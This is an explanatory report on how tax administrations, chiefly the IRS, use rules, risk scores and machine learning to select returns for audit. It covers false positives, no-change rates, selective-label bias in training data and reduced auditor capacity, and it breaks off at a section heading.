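# False positives and limited investigative capacity in automated tax audit selection

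## How tax administrations choose whom to audit

Most tax systems rely on self-reporting. Taxpayers work out what they earned and what they owe, then send in a return. The tax administration accepts most returns as they stand and checks a small number against evidence such as bank statements, receipts or an employer's records. This check is called an audit (the US Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, calls it an "examination"), and this report uses "inspector" for any official who carries one out. No administration has enough inspectors to audit everybody, so each needs a way to choose.

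A tax administration can choose whom to audit by drawing names at random, following up tip-offs, or relying on an experienced inspector's sense that a return looks odd. Increasingly, a computer sorts the returns first. It compares each return with other data, gives it a *risk score* that ranks how likely or how large an error is, and raises a *flag* on cases that officials should consider checking. Some flags are wrong. When a flagged taxpayer owes nothing more, the administration has lost hours it could have used to check someone who does, and the taxpayer has had to find documents to prove that the return was correct.

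### One return, from filing to collection

Suppose a separated father in the United States files a return and claims the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers that is larger for workers with children. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax he owes, the IRS pays him the difference. The clearest account of how the IRS picks returns like his is *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

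Because staff hours limit the total number of audits, the division that handles these credits decides how many of each type to open each month before anyone looks at a taxpayer's return. Its staff use a planning model that draws on the results of past audits. They can tune the model to favour the money that audits protect or bring in, a low share of fruitless audits, short audits, or a high rate of reply from taxpayers. In recent years they have given priority to the money.

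When a father claims a child on his tax return, an IRS system called the Dependent Database compares the claim with outside records, including a federal registry of child support orders and custody and a Social Security file that links newborns to their parents. If the registry places the child with the mother, the return breaks a rule, though the registry may be wrong about where the child lives. A model then scores the suspect returns so that the system can rank them. In systems of this type, the model may use hand-written weights or patterns learned from past audits.

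On at least some routes, an employee screens the return next. In what the IRS calls manual classification, the employee reads the return, decides whether it merits an audit and picks the items to question. Other cases are referrals from another IRS office or a state agency, but most audits in this division come through automated selection, chiefly the Dependent Database. The case then goes to an inspector at an IRS campus who, according to IRS officials, had no part in writing the rules or drawing up the plan.

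The audit is a letter asking the father to show that he qualifies. If the inspector accepts his papers, the IRS closes the case without changing the return, and he gets the credit. If the inspector rejects them, or the father never answers, the IRS changes the return. Unless he contests the new figure, it becomes the assessment, the official statement of what he owes. He can take a dispute to the agency's Independent Office of Appeals or to court. Whatever he still owes after that goes to collection.

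Few audited taxpayers openly disagree with the result. In fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, the IRS closed 497,621 audits and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Only 12,192 taxpayers, or 2.5%, rejected the inspector's finding. Their cases accounted for $12.6 billion, nearly half of the recommended total, so recommended tax is not the same as tax collected. The 2.5% figure also doesn't show that inspectors are nearly always right, because it probably excludes the many people who never reply to an audit letter.

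### Letters, visits and stopped payments

In fiscal year 2025 the IRS conducted 81.0% of its audits by letter and the other 19.0% face to face, in the field. A letter audit usually covers a few items, while in a field audit an inspector may go through the books of a whole business. Letter audits produced $7.7 billion in recommended tax, or roughly $19,000 per audit, and field audits produced $19.1 billion, or roughly $200,000 per audit. Large companies raise the field average considerably, but a count of audits still combines cases that require very different amounts of work.

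Automated letters are separate from audits, although a taxpayer who receives one may well call it an audit. IRS software compares returns with reports from employers and banks and sends letters to people whose figures disagree. The agency closed 987,460 such cases in the year. It closed another 592,773 cases in which it prepared a return for someone who had apparently failed to file, and it sent about 1.4 million notices about math and clerical errors. Audits made up about a sixth of the more than 3.0 million compliance activities that the agency counts in *Compliance presence*, the web version of the same statistics.

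The effect of a flag on the taxpayer also varies. Some flags only open a check, and the refund goes out as usual with questions to follow. GAO found that the division handling the father's case conducts most of its audits before paying the refund, and it freezes the refundable credit until the audit ends. When a return contains an item the law does not allow, such as a deduction above a legal limit, IRS software puts a hold on that amount. Some administrations go further and let a rule deny a claim automatically. A mistaken flag takes up the taxpayer's time and causes worry, and if it stops a payment, the taxpayer also goes without money, possibly money for rent, while the administration finds out whether the flag was right.

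### Counting right and wrong flags

Arguments about audit tools often become confused because people use "accuracy" for several different quantities. A hypothetical group of 1,000 taxpayers is enough to show the differences between them. Here, "non-compliant" means that the taxpayer owes more than the return shows, whether through fraud or an honest mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
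| Non-compliant | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Compliant | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that is non-compliant, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The 90 compliant taxpayers the tool flags are *false positives*. The 40 non-compliant taxpayers it misses are *false negatives*.

Two rates describe the false positives. The *false positive rate* is the share of compliant taxpayers who are flagged, here 90 of 900, or 10%, and it measures an honest taxpayer's risk of being flagged. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 of 150, or 40%, and it is the more useful rate for an inspector opening a flagged file. An official can truthfully report that a tool leaves 90% of honest taxpayers alone even though most of its flags are wrong.

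Precision depends in good part on the base rate of non-compliance. The same tool catches 60% of the non-compliant and wrongly flags 10% of the compliant. In a group where only 20 people in 1,000 are non-compliant, it flags 12 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 others, so its precision falls to about 11%.

Administrations see only the results of finished audits, not this full table. They use those results to compute a *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. If inspectors audited all 150 flagged taxpayers and judged every case correctly, 90 audits would end without a change and the rate would be 60%, which is 100% minus the precision.

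Real no-change rates are harder to interpret, mainly because some taxpayers never respond. When a taxpayer does not answer the letters, or sends papers that the inspector finds insufficient, the IRS closes the case as a "default" and, if it has withheld the refund, counts the result as a change. IRS officials told GAO that between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits closed because the taxpayer never responded in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. If 27 of the 90 compliant taxpayers in the table never replied, the administration would record 63 no-change audits instead of 90, a rate of 42%. The tool would then seem to be right 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

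The figure of 27 may be too high. The officials said that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible claimants among people who do not respond, though they accepted that some exist. GAO asked the IRS to also calculate the rate without default audits, and the IRS agreed.

An audit can also change a return because the taxpayer overpaid. In fiscal year 2025, 16,158 audits ended in refunds totaling $10.4 billion, three quarters of which went to corporations.

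By September 2025, the IRS had closed 498,386 audits of individual returns for tax year 2021, and 65,979 of them, about 13%, ended in no change. The share was 15% among people who reported income of less than $25,000 and 43% among those who reported $10 million or more. Low-income taxpayers probably default more often, and each default on a frozen refund lowers the recorded no-change rate, so these rates alone don't show that the IRS chooses badly among the rich and well among the poor.

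Elsewhere the average is much higher. Across the 40 jurisdictions with comparable data, 59.8% of audits led to an adjustment in 2023, according to *Compliance management*, a chapter of the yearly survey of tax administrations by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). About four in ten audits therefore led to no adjustment. The average covers all audits, including those that inspectors chose themselves, so it does not measure how well algorithms select audits.

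### How few audits there are

The IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023 by the end of fiscal year 2025, or about one in 280. The figure will creep up as the agency opens more audits of recent years. For 2021, the latest year for which the normal time limit has passed, coverage was 0.3%, and it was far from even:

| Returns for tax year 2021 | Share examined |
|---|---|
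| All individuals | 0.3% |
| Income of $25,000 to under $500,000 | 0.2% |
| EITC claimants | 0.7% |
| Income of $1 million to under $5 million | 0.9% |
| Income of $5 million to under $10 million | 3.9% |
| Income of $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| Partnerships | 0.1% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 35.9% |

EITC claimants are audited more often than people with middle incomes. IRS officials told GAO that this is partly because EITC audits are narrow and quick, so the same staff can do more of them. The officials also cited the credit's high rate of improper payments.

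Audit capacity, meaning the inspector hours available or the number of audits they allow, then fell sharply in 2025. The heaviest losses were among revenue agents, the IRS inspectors who examine the financial records of people and businesses. In the first count, the loss was 31%, or more than 3,600 agents, according to Accounting Today's *IRS lost 31% of auditors in DOGE downsizing*. The dismissals fell mainly on recent hires, and the IRS had just been using new money from Congress to hire auditors. That count covered only losses through March 2025 and included probationary staff whose dismissals were still before the courts, according to The Tax Adviser's *Revenue agents who conduct audits lead IRS job losses*.

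The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog that had produced the 31% figure, revised the loss to 26% as of May 2025 (TIGTA, 2025) and put it at about 33% the following year (TIGTA, 2026). "About a third" is a fair summary.

The wider examination and collection workforce also shrank, from 27,217 employees at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 19,612 a year later and 17,517 on 10 January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The last figure is below the 20,098 of 2023, before much of the hiring.

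New audits of individuals fell as the IRS lost staff. The tax news site Taxgirl (2026) reports that the agency started about 387,000 in fiscal year 2024 and about 307,000 in 2025. That is a drop of about a fifth, although the same article puts the overall fall at 30%. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27%, even though the IRS, when it had extra funding, had adopted a strategy of focusing on them.

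When a tax administration loses inspectors, its scoring system still produces as many flags. If the administration in the invented example can manage only 50 audits, it has to leave 100 of its 150 flags unchecked, so ranking them well matters more.

### How far automated selection has spread

Tax administrations used computers to sort returns long before the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). GAO found risk scores in the Dependent Database that nobody had updated since 2001. By 2023, 96.6% of the 58 administrations in the OECD's survey used data science or analytical tools, and 91.4% ran electronic checks during filing.

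Estimates of the share of tax administrations using AI range from under half to over 90%, depending mostly on the source and what it counts. In the OECD survey, 69.0% of administrations used AI in 2023, up from 29.8% in 2018, and another 24.1% were putting it in place. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) includes this last group in its figure of "over 90%". The OECD also keeps a broader inventory, in which the share is 48.5%. That inventory covers 108 administrations, according to *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026).

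A tax administration that uses AI may use it only to run a chatbot, not to choose audits. The OECD reports that in 2024, 64.1% of administrations used AI in risk assessment and 74.4% used it to detect evasion and fraud. These percentages exactly match 25 and 29 out of 39 administrations, so they seem to be shares of the administrations that already use AI. If so, somewhat fewer than half of all those surveyed use it to assess risk.

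In the Commonwealth, where many countries are much poorer than the OECD's members, 80% of tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes or were close to doing so by the end of 2025, compared with 93.1% in the OECD survey. The Commonwealth figure comes from *Intelligent taxation and AI* by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, and draws on a survey the centre ran with the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators. Mittra, Siwale and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* that the centre sent a questionnaire to all 46 member administrations; 10 completed it and 25 answered in part. They call the results "indicative rather than representative", and administrations with nothing to report may well have been more likely to ignore the questionnaire. They also use "AI" loosely, for anything from machine learning to general data analysis.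 Only 27% of respondents had a specialised AI or big data team, and another 33% planned to set one up.

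## How risk scores are made

The surveys count very different methods as "AI", and each wrongly flags honest taxpayers for a different reason. Rules that compare a return with other records flag people whose records are out of date. Scores fitted to past audits flag honest people who resemble past offenders, and models of a normal return flag people whose returns are merely unusual. These methods are easiest to study at the IRS, because federal watchdogs have read its internal documents and published much of what they found, with the most sensitive passages redacted.

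### Rules and matched records

The Dependent Database, which flagged the separated father's claim, is a list of rules that officials wrote and programmers turned into code. Some rules use only tax returns and check filing status, types of income, the size of a credit, or whether an identification number appears twice. Others compare the children on the return with the two outside databases. The system automatically flags a return that a database contradicts and is less likely to flag one that a database confirms. Officials told GAO that most of the rules test whether the child is related to the claimant, whether they live together, and whether someone else has claimed the same child, and that those rules had not changed since 2001.

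The child support registry may hold data on a child if the parents have a divorce decree or the child receives public assistance. It can be out of date because it relies on families to report changes. If a boy moves in with his father in January and nobody tells the state agency, the registry still lists him as living with his mother. The IRS doesn't check entries with the state agencies, and if the father offers a correction, the IRS tells him to raise it with the state agency.

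In 2011 the IRS judged this registry too unreliable for "math error authority", a power to change a return and collect the tax without first giving the taxpayer access to the Tax Court. It kept using the registry to select returns for audits that delay the refund. Officials say the data are a strong sign of risk even if they prove nothing. That defence is fair when a flag only leads to further inquiry, but weaker when the flag also freezes a credit.

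The Social Security file generally covers children born after 1998 and links them only to their parents, so it can't confirm the claim of a grandmother who is lawfully claiming a grandchild she is raising. Some entries also lack a parent's Social Security number, and the two agencies are trying to add the missing numbers. When two returns carry the same child's number, the duplication alone doesn't show whether one claimant is cheating or a stranger mistyped a digit, and the other claimant may be entirely in the right.

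Once a return has broken a rule, a second model scores it. From 2009 until 2024 this was the Systems Research and Application model, which the IRS built by searching old audit results for patterns. It contained 44 rules that predicted a change to the return, each with a "confidence value" for how reliable the prediction was. The score depended on the total of the confidence values and the number of rules broken. GAO noticed that a return could break every rule another return broke, plus others, and still get a lower score. Averaging the confidence values would produce this result. A return that broke one rule worth 0.9 would score 0.9, while a return that broke the same rule and another worth 0.5 would score 0.7, although there would be more reason to suspect it.

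The quirk mattered because the division audits from the top of the list down until it has filled its planned workload. In 2024, the IRS replaced the model with a modern machine learning model, which picked largely different returns in the pilot. Who gets audited therefore depends in good part on the choice of model. The pilot also had a lower no-change rate, but a high share of its audits ended in default, which may explain some of the improvement.

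### Scores learned from random audits

A *supervised* model learns from cases where the answer is already known. The IRS has used one, the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), to score returns for audit since 1969. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) gives the fullest recent official account of it. IRS managers say DIF isn't AI, while TIGTA classes it as supervised learning. About 29% of the field audits closed by the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed in fiscal year 2023 came from DIF, though the share varies widely from year to year.

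DIF is built on audit results from the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to measure compliance. This is a major strength because random audits find honest and dishonest returns in roughly their true proportions, whereas ordinary audits cover only people someone already had a reason to check.

The DIF formula itself is secret, so that taxpayers can't write their returns around it. The underlying method, discriminant analysis, is in any statistics textbook. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum of figures taken from the return:

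score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each *x* is a figure, such as a deduction as a share of income, and each *w* is its weight. To find the weights, the analyst sorts the audited returns into compliant and non-compliant and compares the two groups:

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ is the list of average figures for non-compliant taxpayers, m₀ is the corresponding list for compliant taxpayers, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the figures vary, and vary together, within each group. A figure gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between the groups and it varies little within each group.

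For example, a risk score for self-employed people might use two figures, business costs as a share of receipts and gifts to charity as a share of income. In this example, which uses invented numbers, costs average 50% among the compliant and 65% among the non-compliant, while gifts average 2% and 4% respectively. Within each group, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual distance from the average, is 10 percentage points for costs and 2 for gifts, and the two figures are unrelated. Each figure's weight is the difference between its two averages divided by the square of its standard deviation. Costs get a weight of 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15 and gifts get 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average compliant return scores 8.5 and the average non-compliant return scores 11.75.

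If high costs and large gifts tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.5, the weight on gifts would drop to about 0.17. Much of the information in the gifts would already be in the costs, and the formula uses the matrix S to avoid counting it twice.

A caterer with thin margins might spend 80% of receipts on food and staff and give a tenth of the profit to a church. Every figure is true and documented. With the original weights, the caterer's score is 0.15 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 17, far above the typical cheat's.

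The caterer is an extreme case, but ordinary overlap between the groups also produces many false positives. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the administration flags every return above the midpoint between the two averages. It then catches 82% of the non-compliant and flags 18% of the compliant. With a base rate of 10%, that is about 82 correct flags and 165 false ones for every 1,000 taxpayers, or a precision of one third. The weights already separate the groups as well as any linear formula can with these two figures, though better figures might separate them further.

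A large claim may well raise a DIF score, but in discriminant analysis it does so only to the extent that past random audits have linked such claims to non-compliance. An unusual figure that honest and dishonest people report equally often gets no weight, other things being equal. Popular accounts tend to describe DIF a little differently. Don't Mess With Taxes' *AI's potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears* (2026) says that DIF sets norms for each income bracket and alerts the IRS when someone's claims are noticeably larger.

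Risk scores can become less accurate when tax law changes. When Congress changes a deduction, honest people start to file returns that would have looked suspicious under the old law, and the IRS has to audit a new sample before it can update the weights. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that IRS officials expect a smaller enforcement staff to conduct fewer audits, leaving too few results to retrain the agency's newer models reliably after a change in the law.

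The same technique has performed poorly on corporate returns. The IRS division for large businesses scored these returns with the Discriminant Analysis System, which is related to DIF. An earlier TIGTA review found that nearly half of the returns the division closed in that programme in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 ended with no change.

### Models of a normal return

DIF ranks returns but doesn't identify what an inspector should examine in them. For decades, employees decided that through manual classification. IRS managers were unhappy with this process, partly because it took inspectors away from audits and partly because different employees reached different results from the same pool of returns. In 2017, the agency began developing a replacement, the Form 1040 classification model, named after the individual income tax return.

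The model uses almost every individual return filed for the year, leaving out those the IRS suspects involve identity theft. It computes an expected amount for each line the taxpayer has filled in, based on the relationships between lines across all those returns. The further the reported amount is from the expected one, the higher the line's risk score. The IRS runs the model about six times for each tax year as more returns arrive, and sends the three highest-scoring issues to the inspector, who can drop them or add others.

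TIGTA calls this *unsupervised* learning, because no inspector's verdict goes into it. Nothing in the calculation refers to whether a figure is true. It measures only how far the figure is from what similar people reported, and the two can come apart badly. In the invented case below, both taxpayers earn $70,000 and the model expects each to report $2,000 in gifts to charity. Returns like theirs usually fall within $1,500 of the expected amount, so the score here is the gap divided by $1,500. (The IRS may scale it differently.)

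| | Really gave | Reported | Expected | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer A | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | 12 |
| Taxpayer B | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | 0 |

Taxpayer A inherits some money, donates it and keeps the receipts. Taxpayer B invents a donation but chooses a believable amount. A model that looks for anomalies flags A's honest return and passes B's false one. News reports often gloss over the first error, the false positive. According to Sahadi in *What are your chances of being audited*, an anomaly might mean anything from a mistake to outright fraud. It might also mean that the taxpayer had an unusual year.

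Widespread cheating makes matters worse because it shifts the norm. If most people in a cash trade hide 30% of their takings, the model will predict about $70,000 for a business that takes $100,000, and an owner who reports the full amount will stand out. A companion IRS tool, the Form 1040 *selection* model, partly corrects this. It adds up the line scores into one score for the whole return, and many lines are scored on the assumption that non-compliant people report too little income or too much expense. An owner who reports more income than predicted is then no longer suspicious, though those who hide 30% still look normal.

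The two tools affect false positives differently. The classification model works on returns that DIF has already picked, so its mistakes mostly lead inspectors to check the wrong line. The selection model would determine who gets audited. It has only reached a pilot, where it brought in more tax per inspector hour than the current method but had a higher no-change rate.

Those two results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose one method yields ten audits, eight of which find $2,000 each, and another yields ten equally long audits, five of which find $10,000 each. The second method brings in $50,000 instead of $16,000, but it also audits five compliant people instead of two. Models that look for large gaps may well produce results like the second method's, since a large gap is sometimes a large evasion and sometimes a case like Taxpayer A's. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, IRS managers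 had not decided whether to use the selection model.

The IRS cites saved staff time as the benefit of the classification model. It moved 14 classifiers to audit work and estimates that their extra audits could add about $26 million a year in assessments. This estimate doesn't measure whether the model picks better issues than the classifiers did. The IRS compared the model with manual classification in a controlled pilot before adopting it, but had no continuing process for checking how well the model performs in use.

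The corporate counterpart is the Line Anomaly Recommender, which the IRS has used since March 2021 on companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million. It too estimates every line from the others, scores the gap between each estimate and the reported figure, and gives the return an overall score. The IRS uses it, in place of the Discriminant Analysis System, to choose returns on which new inspectors can learn the work. Employees then screen its output by hand, in some cases with additional filters. They don't see the scores, which prevents them from treating a high score as a finding.

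The IRS tested the Recommender against past audit results before introducing it, but did not run a randomised trial, which its own staff describe as the highest standard. The IRS also keeps no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out. It is therefore unknown whether the tool produces fewer false positives than the system it replaced, under which nearly 50% of audits ended in no change.

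TIGTA suggested combining several models, known as an *ensemble*, and adding industry benchmarks and several years of returns. The IRS replied that it already used ensembles where appropriate. Richer comparisons should help some honest people, such as the caterer, whose costs may look ordinary next to those of other caterers. These comparisons would do little for Taxpayer A, whose gift was out of line with every earlier year. Specialist judgement is another possible correction, and the IRS's separate model for large partnerships combines it with a search for outliers.

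### Looking for firms that exist only on paper

Value added tax (VAT) is open to a type of fraud that a single return may not reveal. A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases and hands over the difference. A shell company can exploit this by selling invoices for goods it never supplied. The buyer uses the invoice to claim a deduction. The shell company may file a return that looks normal, but it disappears without paying the tax it supposedly collected.

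A tax administration that knows who invoices whom can use a firm's trading partners to help identify whether it is a shell. It can map the invoices as a network of firms and compute figures for each firm, such as how many customers it has, what share of its purchases come from known shells, or whether a chain of invoices leads from the firm back to itself. These figures go into a *classifier*, a supervised model that sorts firms into types, alongside ordinary ones such as turnover and tax paid. The classifier estimates the probability that each firm is a shell, and inspectors can visit the addresses of the firms with the highest probabilities.

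Risk scores can flag honest firms because of their suppliers. For example, a small builder might buy 40% of his materials from a wholesaler that sells him real goods but also sells fake invoices to other firms. Once the tax administration identifies the wholesaler as fraudulent, 40% of the builder's purchases come from a known fraud, and he looks much like a customer who bought only fake invoices. New firms can also be wrongly flagged because they often have few customers, thin margins and no history.

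The training data pose a harder problem, which *Who's bogus?* (2018) describes for a classifier built on VAT returns from Delhi. Firms that inspectors have caught are labelled "bogus", but any other firm might be legitimate or an undetected shell. The model has to learn from these unlabelled firms and also make predictions about them. If the modeller counts them all as honest, the undetected shells train the classifier to treat similar firms as legitimate. When the classifier flags an unlabelled firm, only a visit can show whether the flag is correct.

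A firm files several VAT returns, so the model must combine them into one prediction of whether the firm is a shell. The researchers also simulated using the model at past dates, giving it only the data the administration had at the time. Otherwise, facts that came out later, such as the exposure of a firm's main supplier, could make the model look more accurate than it is. Their estimate of $40 million in recovered revenue comes from this simulation.

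### Palantir's SNAP

The IRS has never had a single risk score for all taxpayers. It described a "fragmented landscape" of more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for choosing cases, which had built up over decades and led to duplicated work, gaps in coverage and poor selection. The description comes from contract documents that the magazine WIRED obtained and Don't Mess With Taxes summarises. To fix these problems, the IRS proposed the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP), from the data company Palantir.

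SNAP began as a tool for searching return data by hand. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2023) described it as a cloud platform on which criminal investigators and staff of the division that handles refundable credits could look for fraud, mainly refund fraud, that the existing models, filters and rules had missed. The IRS stated that SNAP used neither supervised nor unsupervised machine learning.

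The agency has since expanded its plans for SNAP. In January 2025 it placed an order for the tool worth up to $11.8 million, according to the contract database HigherGov (2025). WIRED's documents show that the agency also paid Palantir $1.8 million that year to improve the tool so it could find the "highest-value" cases for audit, collection and possible criminal investigation. A further order of $2.25 million, for "fraud detection & compliance analytics", ran from March to June 2026 (HigherGov, 2026).

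As of spring 2026 this version was a pilot. Fawbush reports in *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir's AI and Data Tools* that it is meant to show analysts connections among taxpayers, businesses, assets and transactions, using only data the IRS already holds, and that it will apparently run alongside DIF. Gadget Review's *Palantir's AI Might Be Deciding If Your Taxes Get Audited*, a weaker source, adds that SNAP reads supporting documents and covers disaster claims, clean-energy credits and gift tax returns. If this is correct, disaster claims need particular care, because a family whose house has burned down will report a loss that no model would have predicted.

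None of these accounts gives a scoring method or an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether SNAP flags fewer honest people than the 700 methods it is supposed to bring together. Combining the data may help an inspector quickly find the innocent explanation for an odd return. But if a shared platform wrongly links two people with similar names, the error can spread to audit, collection and criminal work.

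Palantir's other IRS product, Lead and Case Analytics, is easily confused with SNAP, but it generates leads for criminal cases and does not score ordinary returns for audit. Criminal investigators have used it since 2018 to trace connections across tax, bank and other federal data, and the IRS has paid more than $130 million for it, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump's IRS Conduct "Massive-Scale" Data Mining* (2026).

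### Where language models come in

Of the 126 AI projects that the IRS listed in June 2025, 43 dealt with compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. GAO reports that most of the 43 produce a risk score or a recommendation, which an official then reviews. It describes language tools being used for other work, in chatbots for staff and taxpayers, translation, simplifying notices and converting old computer code. The list was incomplete because IRS criminal investigators had left out several AI tools, so it doesn't rule out the use of a language model somewhere in audit selection.

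By late 2026 the IRS was bringing language models closer to the audit. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports a pilot described by Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's return integrity work. Machine-learning models still find the anomalies, and the IRS compares those returns with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. Only then does the new tool start work. It is *agentic*, meaning that it carries out a series of steps by itself. It would read what the taxpayer sends in, summarise it, build the case and pass it to an employee, who makes the decision.

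Clifford also said that the IRS is "99% accurate" in stopping refund fraud through identity theft. The figure seems to be the share of fraud attempts that the agency stops. If so, it doesn't measure how many honest refunds the agency also stops, which depends on the false positive rate.

An agentic assistant could shorten the wait for those people, since somebody has to read their papers before the refund can go out. But it can also cause employees to miss a false positive. If the father sends in forty pages and the assistant's summary leaves out the school letter with his son's address, the flag will still look right to the employee deciding the case.

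## Why past audits mislead the score

A model trained on past audits learns only from returns that somebody chose to audit. The IRS examines about one individual return in 280, and nobody finds out whether the other 279 were right. This matters more because inspectors mostly audit returns that look suspicious instead of choosing at random, so the audited returns differ from the rest. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the audit result a model learns from. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2022) points out that any administration that trains a model on its own audit files faces this problem, and proposes a way around it for Italy.

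### Verdicts for the audited only

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalise the problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. In tax terms, let X stand for the figures on a return, Y = 1 for a non-compliant taxpayer and D = 1 for a decision to audit. The administration wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that someone who files such a return is non-compliant. A model trained on past audits estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among people whom an inspector decided to audit. The two are equal only if the inspector's decision carries no information about compliance beyond what is in X.

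Past audit results usually carry some bias from how inspectors chose whom to audit. Suppose an administration has 10,000 self-employed taxpayers, 2,000 of them in cash trades such as hairdressing. Over the years, its inspectors have audited 150 cash traders, nearly all after a phone call from a former employee, and 50 people in other trades. The database has no record of the calls. The inspectors found 120 of the 150 cash traders non-compliant, and 5 of the 50 others. A model trained on these 200 results learns to flag every cash trader.

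The last column of the table shows the truth about everybody, which no real administration would have.

| | Past audits | All taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the rule | 150 | 2,000 |
| Flagged and non-compliant | 120 | 400 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| All non-compliant | 125 | 1,200 |
| Share of the non-compliant flagged | 96% | 33% |

The rule looks very accurate on past audits, but if the administration now audits the 1,850 cash traders it has never visited, it will find only 280 of them (15%) non-compliant. The old audits succeeded because of the phone calls, but the data recorded only the trade. The rule also misses 800 non-compliant people in other trades, and the old files contain almost no sign of them.

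The usual way to test a model would not expose the error. An analyst normally trains the model on some of the labelled cases and checks its predictions against the rest. Here the cases used for checking would also be audits that followed a phone call, so the rule would pass.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors showed the same effect with records from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff learn how a case turns out only if they investigate it. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained on investigated cases made serious errors about cases that staff had confidently and correctly screened out. The errors appeared only when the test included those cases. In the real data, the model and the staff largely agreed. Selective labels therefore don't always ruin a model, but you can't tell from the labelled cases alone whether they have.

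*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out two conditions under which statisticians can correct for how inspectors chose their cases. The data must include every factor that influenced the choice and is related to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. The unrecorded phone calls violate the first condition. The second fails for any group that inspectors never audit, because outcomes for that group can only be estimated from similar people who were audited.

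De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest trusting experts' judgment on the cases they consistently pass over. That is riskier in tax than in child protection. A tax administration may pass over a group because its audits are slow and difficult, as it probably does with partnerships, and counting the whole group as compliant would train the model to pass over it too.

More audits of the same sort don't help either. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which is about automated services rather than tax, proves that when scores decide which cases people check, a simple estimate can stay wrong however many cases they check.

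Analysts also cannot assume that audited taxpayers are always the worst offenders. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) found that audits in Italy favoured taxpayers with the largest undeclared amounts, not those with the strongest tendency to evade. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that random audits in the United States find the most misreporting among the highest earners, yet the IRS has often audited low- and middle-income people at similar or higher rates.

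### When the inspector finds nothing

The Delhi classifier for shell companies learned from *one-sided labels*, because the only companies whose status was certain were the shells that inspectors had caught. Income tax audits have a similar weakness, even though each ends in either a change or no change. A no-change result is a weak label because the taxpayer may have been compliant or the inspector may have missed unreported cash.

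The tool in the first section's example flagged 60 non-compliant and 90 compliant taxpayers, so perfect audits would give a no-change rate of 60%. If inspectors miss the evasion in 20 of the 60 non-compliant returns, they record 110 no-change audits and the rate rises to 73%. If 27 compliant taxpayers also never answer their letters, and the administration counts them as changes, the rate falls to 55%. The two large errors nearly cancel out, which leaves the rate close to the correct 60%.

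Calculating the false positive rate requires a count of the honest people the tool didn't flag, which past audits don't provide. People often treat the no-change rate as the false positive rate, but the two are different measures, even when the no-change rate is perfectly accurate.

The IRS estimates that inspectors miss nearly half of all underreporting by individuals in its random audits, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The estimate comes from *detection controlled estimation*, a technique that compares inspectors with one another. If two inspectors each audit 20 similar cafés, and one finds an average of $10,000 in hidden income per café while the other finds $5,000, the difference probably lies in the inspectors. The technique controls for other differences between the returns and estimates what a hypothetical "best" inspector would have found on all of them. It generally requires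 each inspector to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income.

For tax years 2014 to 2016, the correction raised the estimate of tax lost each year through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. For sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

The estimate could be too low or too high. If even the best inspector overlooks an offshore account, it is too low. If the "best" inspector is just the harshest and disallows legitimate costs, the technique adjusts everyone else's results towards that mistake, and the estimate is too high. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the technique gives too high or too low a figure. They can't easily test it in the field because the agency can't audit the same taxpayer twice. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers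 and the regular random-audit inspectors reviewed the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million, and generally picked out different issues. This suggests that the technique misses some evasion by the wealthiest taxpayers.

According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was working with an outside group on a new method, which it planned to use in a publication due in summer 2026. Any method of this kind corrects totals but doesn't identify which no-change audits missed something, so a model trained on those audits still learns from records that label some evaders as honest.

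### Going back to the same places

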